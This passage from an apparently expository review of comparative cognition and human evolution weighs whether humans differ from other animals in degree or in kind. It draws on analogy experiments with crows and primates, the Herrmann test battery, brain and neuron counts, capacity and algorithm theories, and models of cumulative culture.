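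Thompson and Flemming more directly challenged the idea that animals only estimate variety. Rhesus monkeys learned to tell six identical icons from six different ones, and their scores did not drop when the experimenters reduced the displays to two icons. Unlike the two baboons, they did no worse on "different" trials. Yet the same monkeys failed the relational matching task over thousands of attempts. If judging variety were enough for that task, they should have passed. Penn and colleagues replied that matching may demand more processing than judging one display, or a finer sense of variety, and that nonhuman species can differ from one another. They may be right, but it is hard to test an account that attributes every success to a sense of variety and every failure to too little of it. They did, however, propose experiments without language that could prove them wrong.

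Gary Lupyan agreed that animals fail to reason about roles as people do, but questioned whether people are born with the ability. He suggested that external symbols, such as words and numerals, might create the gap between humans and other animals. Humans would then need only improvements of degree, such as better memory and closer attention to one another, to invent symbols and benefit from them. Having symbols would change their thinking in kind.

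Lupyan's evidence came mostly from people. Four- and five-year-olds who saw three objects of different sizes could carry the pattern over to new objects if they heard the first three called "daddy", "mommy" and "baby", but not without the labels. An adult patient with severe trouble finding words performed much like these children, and labels helped about as much. In another reply, Gentner and Christie added that three-year-olds choose at random on the relational matching task with pairs, but do far better if someone names the relation. They also cited an experiment in which four chimpanzees with symbol training passed the task and a fifth without it failed.

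Three orangutans and a gorilla passed that task without any symbol training, so symbols can't be essential to it, though they may matter a great deal for harder kinds of reasoning. Penn and colleagues agree that people need language and culture to realise their full ability, but insist that only humans are born with the potential. They ask why no other species can use symbols as humans do. Lupyan's improvements of degree are one possible answer. The experiments can't show which of the two explanations is right, because the people tested had grown up with language.

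The dispute with Darwin may also be smaller than it seems. Gordon Burghardt, replying to Penn and colleagues, borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Mortimer Adler. Water and ice differ in kind, yet the difference comes from a smooth change in temperature. Burghardt thought Penn and colleagues believed in this sort of difference, a threshold effect. Like Thomas Suddendorf, Penn and colleagues also accept Darwin's point that the gap exists only because the species in between died out.

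### Crows that matched pairs without training

Later experiments dealt with some of the objections about training and hints from experimenters. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) first taught two hooded crows to match cards by colour, shape or number of items. The birds saw pairs of items only after this training. In three-quarters of the trials with pairs, the correct pair repeated the sample's size, shape or colour, and the crows found mealworms only if they chose it. In the rest, none of these features repeated, so only the relation between the items in each pair could guide the crows. They found mealworms whichever pair they chose in these trials, so the rewards couldn't teach them the answer. A screen kept the bird and the experimenter from seeing each other.

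In the first sessions with size, shape and colour, the two crows chose the right pair in 56 of the 72 relational trials (78%), compared with about 36 expected from guessing. They did no worse on these than on the trials where they could look for something that repeated, which they got right 73% of the time.

So an animal can pass without a primate's brain, a language or any training on the task itself. The crows might still have been judging how varied each pair was, because two matching shapes are less varied than two different ones. Smirnova and colleagues warn that it would be premature to assume that crows and people solve the task in the same way. They also think the earlier training gave the birds a broad concept of sameness. A later review by Smirnova, Obozova and colleagues, *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?*, suggests that success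 may depend critically on the kind of matching an animal has already learned. If so, an untrained animal's failure would be weak evidence about what its species can do.

Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues found in *Analogical reasoning in amazons* that Amazon parrots could also match relations without training on the task. Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues had earlier found the first evidence of the ability in a monkey from the Americas, in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (2011), but their displays contained several items, which should make variety easier to judge.

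*Recursive sequence generation in crows* examined sequences in which one pair sits inside another, as in { ( ) }. Penn and colleagues had argued that no living animal except humans could reason about such hierarchies. Two carrion crows learned to peck four brackets on a touchscreen in nested order, which a bird pecking at random would do about 4% of the time. The experimenters then combined two pairs that had both been on the inside during training, so one of them now had to go on the outside. They rewarded any order of pecks on these trials, but the crows could still produce nested sequences. The shapes and colours of the brackets showed which ones belonged together, which is more help than a listener gets from the words in a sentence, but the crows were still applying the pattern to brackets they had never seen together.

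### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Experiments on one ability can't show whether people are better at everything. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school. The researchers reasoned that if humans only have more general intelligence than apes, the children should be ahead by about the same amount on both kinds of task, but if humans have a special talent for learning from each other, children this young should be ahead mainly on the social tasks.

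The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and working out which tool would do a job. The social ones included copying a solution, following a pointing finger and guessing what someone was trying to do. The average percentages of correct responses were as follows:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
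| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' aims and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

These scores don't fit well with an all-round human advantage at the age of two and a half. But although the children and chimpanzees tied on physical tasks overall, they differed on some of them. The chimpanzees were far better at using a stick to fetch a reward, succeeding 74% of the time against the children's 23%. The children were better at the three other tasks about causes, such as using a rattling noise to work out where a reward was. Without the stick task, the average scores on tasks about causes would have been about 80% for the children and 63% for the chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the real human speciality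 might therefore be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That interpretation would be closer to the view of Penn and colleagues.

Much of the gap between the children and the chimpanzees on social tasks comes from learning by watching, which the researchers measured with just three trials. Without it, the children's social average falls to about 69% and the chimpanzees' rises to about 49%, so the gap shrinks from 38 points to 20. All three species did about equally well on one social task, pointing to a cup to get a reward.

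The chimpanzees had an average age of ten, so the study compared toddlers with much more mature apes. Nobody doubts that human adults would have done better. A defender of general intelligence could also object that the tests measured how well the participants handled unfamiliar problems rather than how quickly they improved. *The lemur baseline* describes the general intelligence hypothesis as the idea that larger brains bring faster learning and a larger memory. If children learn faster than apes, the effect might be barely visible at age two but large by age ten.

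Human experimenters tested all the participants, which may have favoured the children. The apes lived in sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people, but they were still being tested by another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that apes responded differently to a human than to another ape. They also measured how readily each participant approached new people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and an ape's boldness didn't predict its social score.

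R. Allen Gardner, in his reply to Penn and colleagues, also objected that the experimenters in this experiment were in full view and might have given hints without meaning to. He recalled Basso, a chimpanzee in the Frankfurt zoo who seemed to do arithmetic by picking out numbered cards. Her keeper believed that she was reading his mind. To test this, the researcher Karl Marbe asked him to think of wrong answers, and she chose those. Further tests showed that she was picking the card he was unknowingly looking at. If children are better than apes at reading such hints, that might explain part of their lead. But hints should also have helped them on the physical tasks, where they did no better than the apes.

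Another reason for caution is that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, according to Herrmann and colleagues. Few people would conclude that dogs are closer to us in intelligence than chimpanzees are. Dogs' ancestors adapted to life with humans, and an interest in what humans are doing probably helps on the social tasks.

Results from other species raise doubts about the physical tasks too. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that their results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If monkeys do about as well as chimpanzees, and chimpanzees about as well as toddlers, the tests may be too coarse to detect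 an important difference in ability. Guessing adds to this problem, because a participant could score by luck on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

### Does anything general vary among animals?

The same data bear on the question in van Schaik's review of whether animals have a general factor of their own. In all three species, individuals who were better at holding back an impulse also tended to do better on physical tasks, but not on social ones. This is some evidence of a shared influence across several kinds of problem, though not across everything Herrmann and colleagues measured.

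To compare species, researchers would need something like an IQ test that suited all of them, but *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* points out that none exists. Crows have done well at using tools and remembering where they hid food, but each skill could be a separate adaptation to a particular way of life. The Herrmann tests come closest to such a test in breadth, and *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that researchers have given all or part of them to ten more primate species and four kinds of parrot. Even with more tests, researchers would still have to decide how much each one should count, which is also a problem for Legg and Hutter's formula.

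### How much a pass or a failure can show

Animals can fail a test because they don't want to take part. In the Herrmann study, apes that approached unfamiliar things more quickly did better on physical tasks, so some of the low scores may reflect wariness. Animals can also fail for lack of experience. In another reply to Penn and colleagues, Edward Wasserman pointed out that newborn babies show no sign of reasoning about relations either, yet nobody takes this as proof that humans can't do it. He asked whether pigeons might do better with the kind of upbringing that brings out the ability in children. Penn and colleagues found the idea extreme, because even the best-taught apes, dolphins and parrots remain far from matching ordinary people.

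A passed test can also have more than one explanation. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that before a person searches for an object, chimpanzees look towards the place where the person wrongly believes it to be, even though the chimpanzees know it has gone. This suggests some grasp of false belief, an ability that many researchers had thought uniquely human. But the chimpanzees might instead have learned that people search where they last saw a thing, which would let them predict the search correctly without any idea of what people believe.

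Research on scrub-jays runs into the same difficulty. These birds hide food, and sometimes move it if another bird was watching. Emery and Clayton found that only jays that had stolen food did this, and concluded that the birds were using their own experience to predict what a watcher would do. Penn and Povinelli had suggested a simpler explanation, comparing the jays to monkeys that have just been attacked and then attack a third monkey. Emery and Clayton replied that the jays had stolen food months earlier, so a passing mood couldn't explain their behavior. This makes Penn and Povinelli's explanation unlikely, but there could be other simple ones.

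People also take shortcuts. Someone told that Abe is taller than Bill and Bill is taller than Charles might picture the three in a row and see that Abe is taller than Charles, without using logic. Siegal and Varley argue that children often do this, and that we count them as having solved the problem. It would be unfair to hold animals to a stricter standard. To claim a difference in mechanism, researchers would have to show not just a difference in scores but that people solve a problem in a way that animals can't.

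In all these tests, the experimenter also knows the answer in advance. Building a ship, by contrast, takes years of accumulated skill and raises new problems that nobody set. A small difference in how well two species learn might hardly show in an afternoon of testing but make an enormous difference over a lifetime, or over many generations if each could build on what the last had learned.

A few projects have followed animals for years to see how much they could learn. Gardner and his colleagues raised chimpanzees in homelike conditions and talked to them in sign language. Over five years, the chimpanzees' vocabulary and the length of their utterances grew in patterns similar to those of human children, more slowly but without reaching a plateau. Gardner took this as evidence of continuity between chimpanzees and humans. By age five, however, children are already asking questions and learning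 from the answers, and the gap between them and chimpanzees widens every year after that.

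## Brains, genes and fossils: whether a larger quantity of the same thing was enough

Children may pull ahead of chimpanzees simply because they have more brain to learn with. Skulls preserve a record of how that difference arose, since the space inside a skull closely matches the size of the brain it held. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give average volumes for the hominins, the human branch of the ape family:

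| | Average volume (ml) | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees today | 405 | – |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens* today | 1,330 | over 500 |

The early averages are based on only a few skulls, and the species do not form a single line of descent. But each average is at most about 37% larger than the one in the row above, so there is no sign of a single leap in brain size.

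Researchers disagree about whether brains grew in bursts or gradually. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (2023), which draws on 193 fossils, finds that brains stayed close to ape size until roughly two million years ago and then grew much faster in *Homo*. Tattersall and colleagues call the growth extremely episodic and irregular. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body size, and found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. The disagreement may be partly about timescale. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) point out that a weak but persistent pressure looks like noise over short periods and like a trend over long ones.

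### Counting neurons

Brain volume is an imperfect guide to the number of neurons, because some animals have bigger neurons than others. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compared 41 species. By its formulas, a primate cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 12 times as heavy, while in the other mammals it covered, the cortex is about 49 times as heavy. Primates can therefore fit many more neurons into a large brain than those other mammals can. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) puts the African elephant's at only 5.6 billion, the chimpanzee's at an estimated 8 billion, and the gorilla's and orangutan's at about 9 billion.

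On these figures, people have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, in the usual primate proportions. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found that the prefrontal region, which many researchers had thought was specially enlarged in humans, holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike. Herculano-Houzel (2012) sums up this view in her title, *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*.

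Neuron counts are rough, and they can't show how the neurons are connected. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the human total could be from 61 to 99 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) describes three studies of the cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each study some people had about twice as many as others. If those differences are real and not counting errors, two people can differ in neuron count by as much as the average person differs from a chimpanzee. It would then be hard to believe that the number of neurons is the whole explanation.

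Genetics helps explain where the extra neurons came from. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (2020) describes experiments with organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish. One phase of division in the cells that give rise to neurons lasted 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee tissue. The paper suggests that small changes in gene regulation could have prolonged growth before birth and allowed these cells more early rounds of division. One extra round in which every such cell split in two would double their number, about the difference between the two species. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* (2014) proposes a different candidate, extra copies of a DNA sequence that codes for part of a protein.

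So a small genetic change could produce a much larger brain. This supports the second premise of the five-step argument, that the biological change was small, at least for brain size. It leaves open whether other genetic changes altered how the brain works.

### More capacity and no special module

If extra neurons were the main change, that one change has to explain language, mathematics, toolmaking and politics. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that it can. They propose that evolution increased the brain's general capacity for information, meaning how much it can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning in a given time.

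Cantlon and Piantadosi reject "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human success to one special innate ability. Candidates include grammar, imitation, understanding other minds and the relational reasoning that Penn and colleagues favour. Researchers tend to pick the ability they study, and they can't all be right. None of these abilities would explain why people also learn simple associations faster than other primates and remember more objects.

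The first is that other species should have some success with every supposedly human ability. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned to open a puzzle box in one or two stages by watching others, but only children managed all three stages. In another project, researchers raised a child and a bonobo with similar exposure to language, then tested them for nine months, when the child was about two and the bonobo about eight. The child's utterances grew from an average of 1.9 units of meaning to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. Yet the bonobo understood new spoken requests and knew the difference between putting water in the cola and putting cola in the water. He had the most trouble when asked for two things at once, such as peas and sweet potatoes, which Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute to the load on his memory.

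These results are evidence against the view that animals lack these abilities entirely. They are weaker evidence against Penn and colleagues, who accept that animals pass many tests but think they do it differently from humans.

The second prediction is that humans should do better even on very simple tasks. In one, the subject must learn that food is always under the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508, while children aged three to five needed about 200. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. In another test, monkeys' memories faded about three times as fast as people's, and pigeons' about three times as fast as monkeys'.

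A special talent for grammar or mind-reading would not obviously help with the odd-one-out task. But children may know that an adult who lays out three objects has a rule in mind, while an animal first has to discover that there is a rule. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction explains part of the human lead.

Their third prediction is that a small increase in capacity can produce a new kind of ability. Suppose a learner sees the sequence ABABABAB, but can only hold the first few letters in mind. It can store them as a list, or as the rule "repeat A B". If each letter and the word "repeat" take up one unit of memory, the costs are as follows:

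| Letters held in mind | Cost of the list | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 3 |
| ABA | 3 | 3 |
| ABAB | 4 | 3 |
| ABABABAB | 8 | 3 |

A learner who can remember only two or three letters of the sequence ABAB... has not seen anything repeat in full, and the rule is no shorter than the list of letters. ABA could just as well be the start of ABAC. With four letters, the rule becomes the shorter description, and a learner who finds it can continue the sequence forever. The ability to find the pattern therefore appears all at once, even though memory grows one letter at a time.

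Cantlon and Piantadosi got a similar result from a computer model that searches for the shortest program able to produce a sequence. For short sequences, generally no program was shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Patterns became detectable once the model could hold more than four or five items in memory.

This theory holds that the mechanisms of intelligence are continuous between humans and earlier species, but that ability rises in a step. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says Darwin was right that humans differ from other animals in degree, but that these differences lead to differences in kind.

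The example shows that such a step is possible, but there are reasons to doubt that humans and chimpanzees are on opposite sides of it. A learner can predict ABABAB without holding four letters in mind, by learning that B follows A and A follows B. This method fails when the letters keep changing, as in ABBA, CDDC, EFFE, so sequences like these are a better test of the theory. A more serious problem is that other primates can remember four things. After a year of practice, chimpanzees who saw five numerals flash on a screen could touch their positions in order about as well as people. Baboons can remember sequences of three or four locations, compared with six for people. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that the items must also be available to the rest of the mind, but they admit that capacity in this broad sense is hard to measure.

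Children's development gives the theory mixed support. Between the ages of three and five, children who are better at combining several relations also tend to be better at understanding false beliefs, as the theory predicts. Cantlon and Piantadosi think children learn to handle rules with four items around this time. But they also cite a scale that places the ability to handle relations among four items at age 11, which makes it hard to say when children reach the threshold.

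They also cite a theorem about computers. If a computer's memory grows too slowly as its inputs get longer, it can't recognise patterns with unlimited nesting, such as brackets within brackets. Slightly faster growth can remove this limit. But the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, and both human and chimpanzee brains have a fixed size. People lose track after about two levels of nesting in some kinds of sentence, so they too seem to be short of memory.

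Evidence from other species is also unsettled. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that crows pack neurons about as densely as monkeys do and perform about as well on many tasks. But *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) finds only ambiguous evidence, even among primates, that more neurons alone improve thinking. Guppies bred for larger brains seem to benefit from having more neurons, while a study of laboratory mice found no such effect.

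### Better algorithms

Yudkowsky thinks the number of neurons mattered much less than how the brain used them. He argued in 2013 that growth alone would have taken much less time, because an organ's size can change quickly under strong selection.

Fossils show that brains grew slowly, tripling in size over the roughly three million years between *Australopithecus afarensis* and people today. Growth of just 0.1% per generation would have tripled them in about 1,100 generations, or less than 30,000 years. Yudkowsky's explanation is that larger brains were not worth having until better algorithms could make use of them. But larger brains also need more food and make childbirth harder, and either could have slowed growth regardless of the algorithms.

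He also makes an argument based on energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same thinking with 19%. The body can use the saved energy for anything, including its immune system. If the animal can already outwit every deer it hunts, more thinking is worth little, and natural selection will favour a smaller brain. The brain will grow only if the improvement makes extra neurons more valuable than before. Similarly, when light bulbs become more efficient, people may use so much more light that they spend more on it in total, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

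Hominin brains grew even though they used a lot of energy. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in the brain's algorithms must have increased the benefit of a larger brain, so that hominins with larger brains thought better and left more descendants.

Yudkowsky grants that this is very little evidence of how large the returns were, or of what a bigger brain would achieve with the same algorithms. An animal's number of descendants is also an imperfect measure of how well it thinks. John von Neumann, whom Yudkowsky uses as his example of extreme human intelligence, had one child. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, but a healthy childhood could improve both. Since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, Yudkowsky doubts that selection for size has been strong in recent times.

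The argument has other weaknesses. Thinking could have become more valuable without any change in algorithms, for instance because there was more to learn from other people. Better food could have made it easier to meet a large brain's energy needs. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which brains grow to human size without direct selection for larger brains. In the model, brain size increases because it is genetically linked to the development of ovarian follicles, where eggs mature. This shows that an organ that uses a lot of energy can grow without direct selection for its size, though it doesn't prove that human brains grew because of this genetic link.

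Yudkowsky may disagree with Cantlon and Piantadosi less than it seems. He thinks better algorithms and extra neurons each make the other more useful, since a clever algorithm would do little for an animal with a brain the size of a spider's. If each multiplies the effect of the other, there may be no good way to separate their contributions.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect little new machinery. A complex organ evolves step by step, because a mutation that only helps in combination with another can't spread until the other is common. By his calculation, a mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees. That is enough time for a few hundred such changes one after another, though many more could have spread at the same time.

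### Tools, fire and symbols

A skull doesn't show which algorithms the brain used, so researchers look for signs of what hominins could do. If the range of problems they could solve grew suddenly, many new skills should appear at around the same time.

The earliest stone tools don't fit this pattern. Tattersall and colleagues date them to before 2.8 million years ago and attribute them to *Australopithecus* or its close relatives. They consider toolmaking arguably the most important mental innovation in human evolution, and beyond anything today's great apes do. Yet brains did not grow noticeably in the species that made the tools. Much later, *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of around 430 ml. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) nevertheless credits it with sophisticated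 tools. Either a brain of that size is enough for such tools, or brain size is a poor guide to ability.

Traces of fire appear at scattered sites from about a million years ago, but become common only in roughly the last 400,000 years. Ben‐Dor and Barkai report that the number of steps needed to make a tool stayed almost flat until about 600,000 years ago and then rose. By then, brains had been growing for well over a million years. We would expect this delay if ability depended on brain size passing a critical value, but also if skills had to build up over many generations.

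Other measures changed at other times. The length of cutting edge that toolmakers got from a given weight of stone rose sharply until the time of the Neanderthals and then levelled off. The greatest distance that people moved stone increased about a hundredfold, to several hundred kilometres by the height of the last Ice Age. Someone looking for a jump could find one at several dates, depending on the measure they chose.

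The best-known candidate for a jump is the "human revolution" of around 50,000 years ago, when cave art, ornaments and more varied tools seem to appear in quick succession. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change had reorganised the brain by then. If he is right, the threshold was a change in how the brain worked, and it came very late, long after human brains had reached their modern size.

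Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in 2000 that the revolution never happened, because its supposed components had appeared in Africa at different times and places over more than 200,000 years. In their view, the change looks sudden in Europe because modern humans arrived there with skills that had developed elsewhere. Later finds have strengthened their case. Engraved pieces of ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa are more than 70,000 years old, and shell beads from Morocco are older than 100,000 years. Some African populations also began to separate well over 100,000 years ago. Their living descendants have the same mental abilities as everyone else, so a mutation 50,000 years ago would have had to reach all of these populations.

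Tattersall and colleagues still think that modern thought was a break with the past. They believe that people spontaneously invented language, using brains already capable of it, and that this made symbolic thinking possible. Part of their evidence is that the average human brain has shrunk by about 11% since the Ice Age, so our way of thinking can't simply be the result of a trend towards larger brains. The shrinkage does show that a larger brain isn't always better, but it doesn't rule out an earlier period in which growth mattered. Yudkowsky's energy argument also allows for brains to shrink once the benefit of extra thinking no longer justifies the energy it uses.

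The archaeological record is also incomplete. Wood and hides usually rot, and songs leave no trace. A lack of early beads doesn't show that no one could make them.

### Extinct relatives and the cascade

Like Darwin, the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf attributes the apparent gap between human and animal minds to the extinction of our closest relatives. In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), he adds that Penn and colleagues are premature in tracing the difference to a single trait.

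These extinctions left a wide gap in brain volume between humans and the other living apes. Our brains are about 1,330 ml. Gorilla and orangutan brains are only about a third that size (Herculano-Houzel and Kaas, 2011, *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*). About 110,000 years ago, *Homo erectus* was still living on Java, with a brain of roughly 1,000 ml, and Neanderthals were living in Europe. A scientist of that time could have tested species with a range of brain sizes, but we don't know what the tests would have shown. The minds of these species might have differed as gradually as their brains, or some might have resembled ours while others were much closer to an ape's.

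The extinction of the Neanderthals also weakens one of Yudkowsky's arguments. He says that if each improvement in intelligence had been harder to evolve than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader, just as many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of all the others. Because humans are far ahead in intelligence, he infers that improvements did not become much harder. But the Neanderthals were close competitors, and we may be alone mainly because they and others like them died out. Yudkowsky can still ask why chimpanzees have not developed even a simple language.

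His own answer is that one improvement led to another. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he guesses that our ancestors became better at predicting one another, which helped them understand themselves, which in turn made language possible. Language led to politics, which rewarded people who could outwit their rivals. He doesn't insist on the details or the order, but he argues that chimpanzees never took the first step, while our ancestors "fell up the stairs", each step making the next more likely. Natural selection could have worked at a constant rate throughout and still produced what looks like a jump.

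Püschel and colleagues found that brain growth accelerated, which fits this idea, and they note that the acceleration is consistent with feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language. Such a long trend is also unusual. Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite a survey of 251 fossil sequences in which sustained change in one direction best described only 5%. They suggest that hominins kept changing because their solutions to one problem helped create the next.

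However, this kind of feedback makes it doubtful that selection was constant. If politics rewarded quick wits, selection for intelligence must have become stronger, and by 2013 Yudkowsky thought it almost certainly had. Brain growth could then have accelerated even if each improvement was no easier to reach than the last.

The cascade also continued after brains had stopped growing. In Yudkowsky's account, farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing.

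## Culture and language as the source of the human advantage

Writing let people use ideas that someone else had worked out centuries earlier, without any change to the human brain. Some researchers attribute most of the human advantage to this kind of inheritance. They think an individual human is not vastly cleverer than another ape, but starts life with access to the work of millions of people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea back to at least 1714, when Bernard Mandeville credited human achievements more to time and joint effort than to individual genius.

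Researchers use the term "cumulative culture" for knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. If cumulative culture explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, the ability to build rockets is mainly evidence of how long people have accumulated ideas, and much weaker evidence of what a single human mind can do.

### What people inherit

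Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, is a leading proponent of this view. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, he points to European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia, who often couldn't find food, travel or make suitable clothes in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. A standard example is Robert Burke, who set out to cross the Australian desert in 1860. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, neither advanced technology nor long exposure to the desert made up for what his expedition didn't know.

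The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals, so surviving in such places must take more than a human brain. But comparing people who have the right culture with people who don't can't show how much the brain contributes. For that, we would have to give the same culture to humans and chimpanzees. The closest experiments have raised apes in human homes, and those apes learned far less than children do.

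Henrich also thinks culture shaped the human body. People have small stomachs and short colons for primates of their size because cooking does part of the work of digestion. He believes brains tripled in size because our ancestors needed to acquire, store and organise cultural information, such as which plants work as medicines. If so, culture was a cause of large brains as well as a result. *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017) points out, however, that social learning could also reduce the pressure to be clever, because an animal that can copy its neighbour's solution has less need to find its own.

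If the human advantage comes largely from culture, larger and better-connected groups should have better technology, even when their members are no cleverer. Henrich cites studies of Pacific islands, where larger populations had more sophisticated fishing tools. He also cites a burst of innovation in Britain after 1840, when anyone could post a letter for a penny, and a fall in innovation in the United States when Prohibition closed the saloons where people swapped ideas. Each case has other possible explanations; a large island may have more kinds of fishing ground, for instance. But the effects of cheap postage are hard to attribute to a change in people's brains.

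The most disputed case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia after the last Ice Age. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland, and archaeologists have found bone tools in older layers but not in recent ones. Henrich has argued that the population was too small to keep its most difficult skills. Most learners end up slightly worse than the best craftsman and a few end up better, so a small group may go for generations without anyone good enough to make up the loss. Critics reply that Tasmanians may have given up tools they no longer needed, and that stone and bone are only a small part of what people make.

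Experiments suggest that technology can also improve without anyone understanding it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes studies in which chains of volunteers passed on designs for things like paper aeroplanes and baskets. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when people could teach or talk to one another, and in larger or partly connected groups. In some experiments, participants improved designs just by copying whatever had succeeded, even though they had the wrong idea of why it worked.

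### How accurate copying has to be

Many animals learn from each other, but their traditions rarely become more complex. One possible reason is that they copy less accurately than people do. Suppose someone invents a skill and teaches it to one learner, who teaches the next, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The skill reaches the first learner with probability *p*, the second with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of people who ever have the skill, including the inventor, is 1 / (1 − *p*), the same sum as for neutrons in uranium below the critical point. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles this number from 10 to 20.

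A longer chain gives more people a chance to improve the skill. Suppose that each of them has a 5% chance of doing so, and that each improved version starts a chain of its own:

| Chance of copying correctly | Expected length of chain | Expected improvements per chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 2.5 |

Improvements eventually stop if a chain produces less than one on average, but they can continue without limit if it produces more than one. So a small gain in copying accuracy could turn a species whose traditions die out into one whose culture keeps growing. This would be a threshold effect in culture, not in how well any individual thinks. Better inventors could also move a species across this threshold, because doubling each person's chance of improving the skill has the same effect as doubling the length of the chain.

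The 5% is only an illustration, and real learners usually have more than one teacher. *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) calculates how much the number of teachers matters. If everyone learns from one randomly chosen member of the previous generation, the share of the population with the skill is multiplied by *p* each time. Even with *p* at 0.9, only about 12% of the original share is left after 20 generations. Individuals who rediscover the skill can keep it going, but if it stays common this way, many of them would have found it without any teacher.

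With several teachers, a skill can last indefinitely if *p* times the number of teachers is more than 1. For two teachers, *p* has to be above 0.5. At 0.4 the skill disappears, at 0.6 about 56% of the population ends up with it, and at 0.7 about 82% does. With ten teachers, a *p* of 0.23 is enough for 90% of the population to have it.

Enquist and colleagues think that a copying accuracy as high as 0.9 is rare in humans and rarer still in other animals. Birdsong is one of the most accurately copied animal traditions, yet young birds miscopy 15–25% of it in each generation, even though they learn from several tutors. So it may have mattered a great deal that human children could learn from many adults. A species could cross this threshold by becoming more sociable, without becoming more intelligent.

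A group can keep a skill alive without building on it. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated groups that started with two simple skills out of a possible ten. In each of 5,000 steps, a group invented another of the ten, combined two skills it already had, modified one, or lost one. The rate of loss represented inaccurate copying. Culture built up only when losses made up half of the steps or fewer, and it became much richer when losses fell from 50% to 40% of steps. The rate of loss explained 75% of the variation in how far culture accumulated, and the rate of combination explained 30%. The rate of new inventions made no significant difference.

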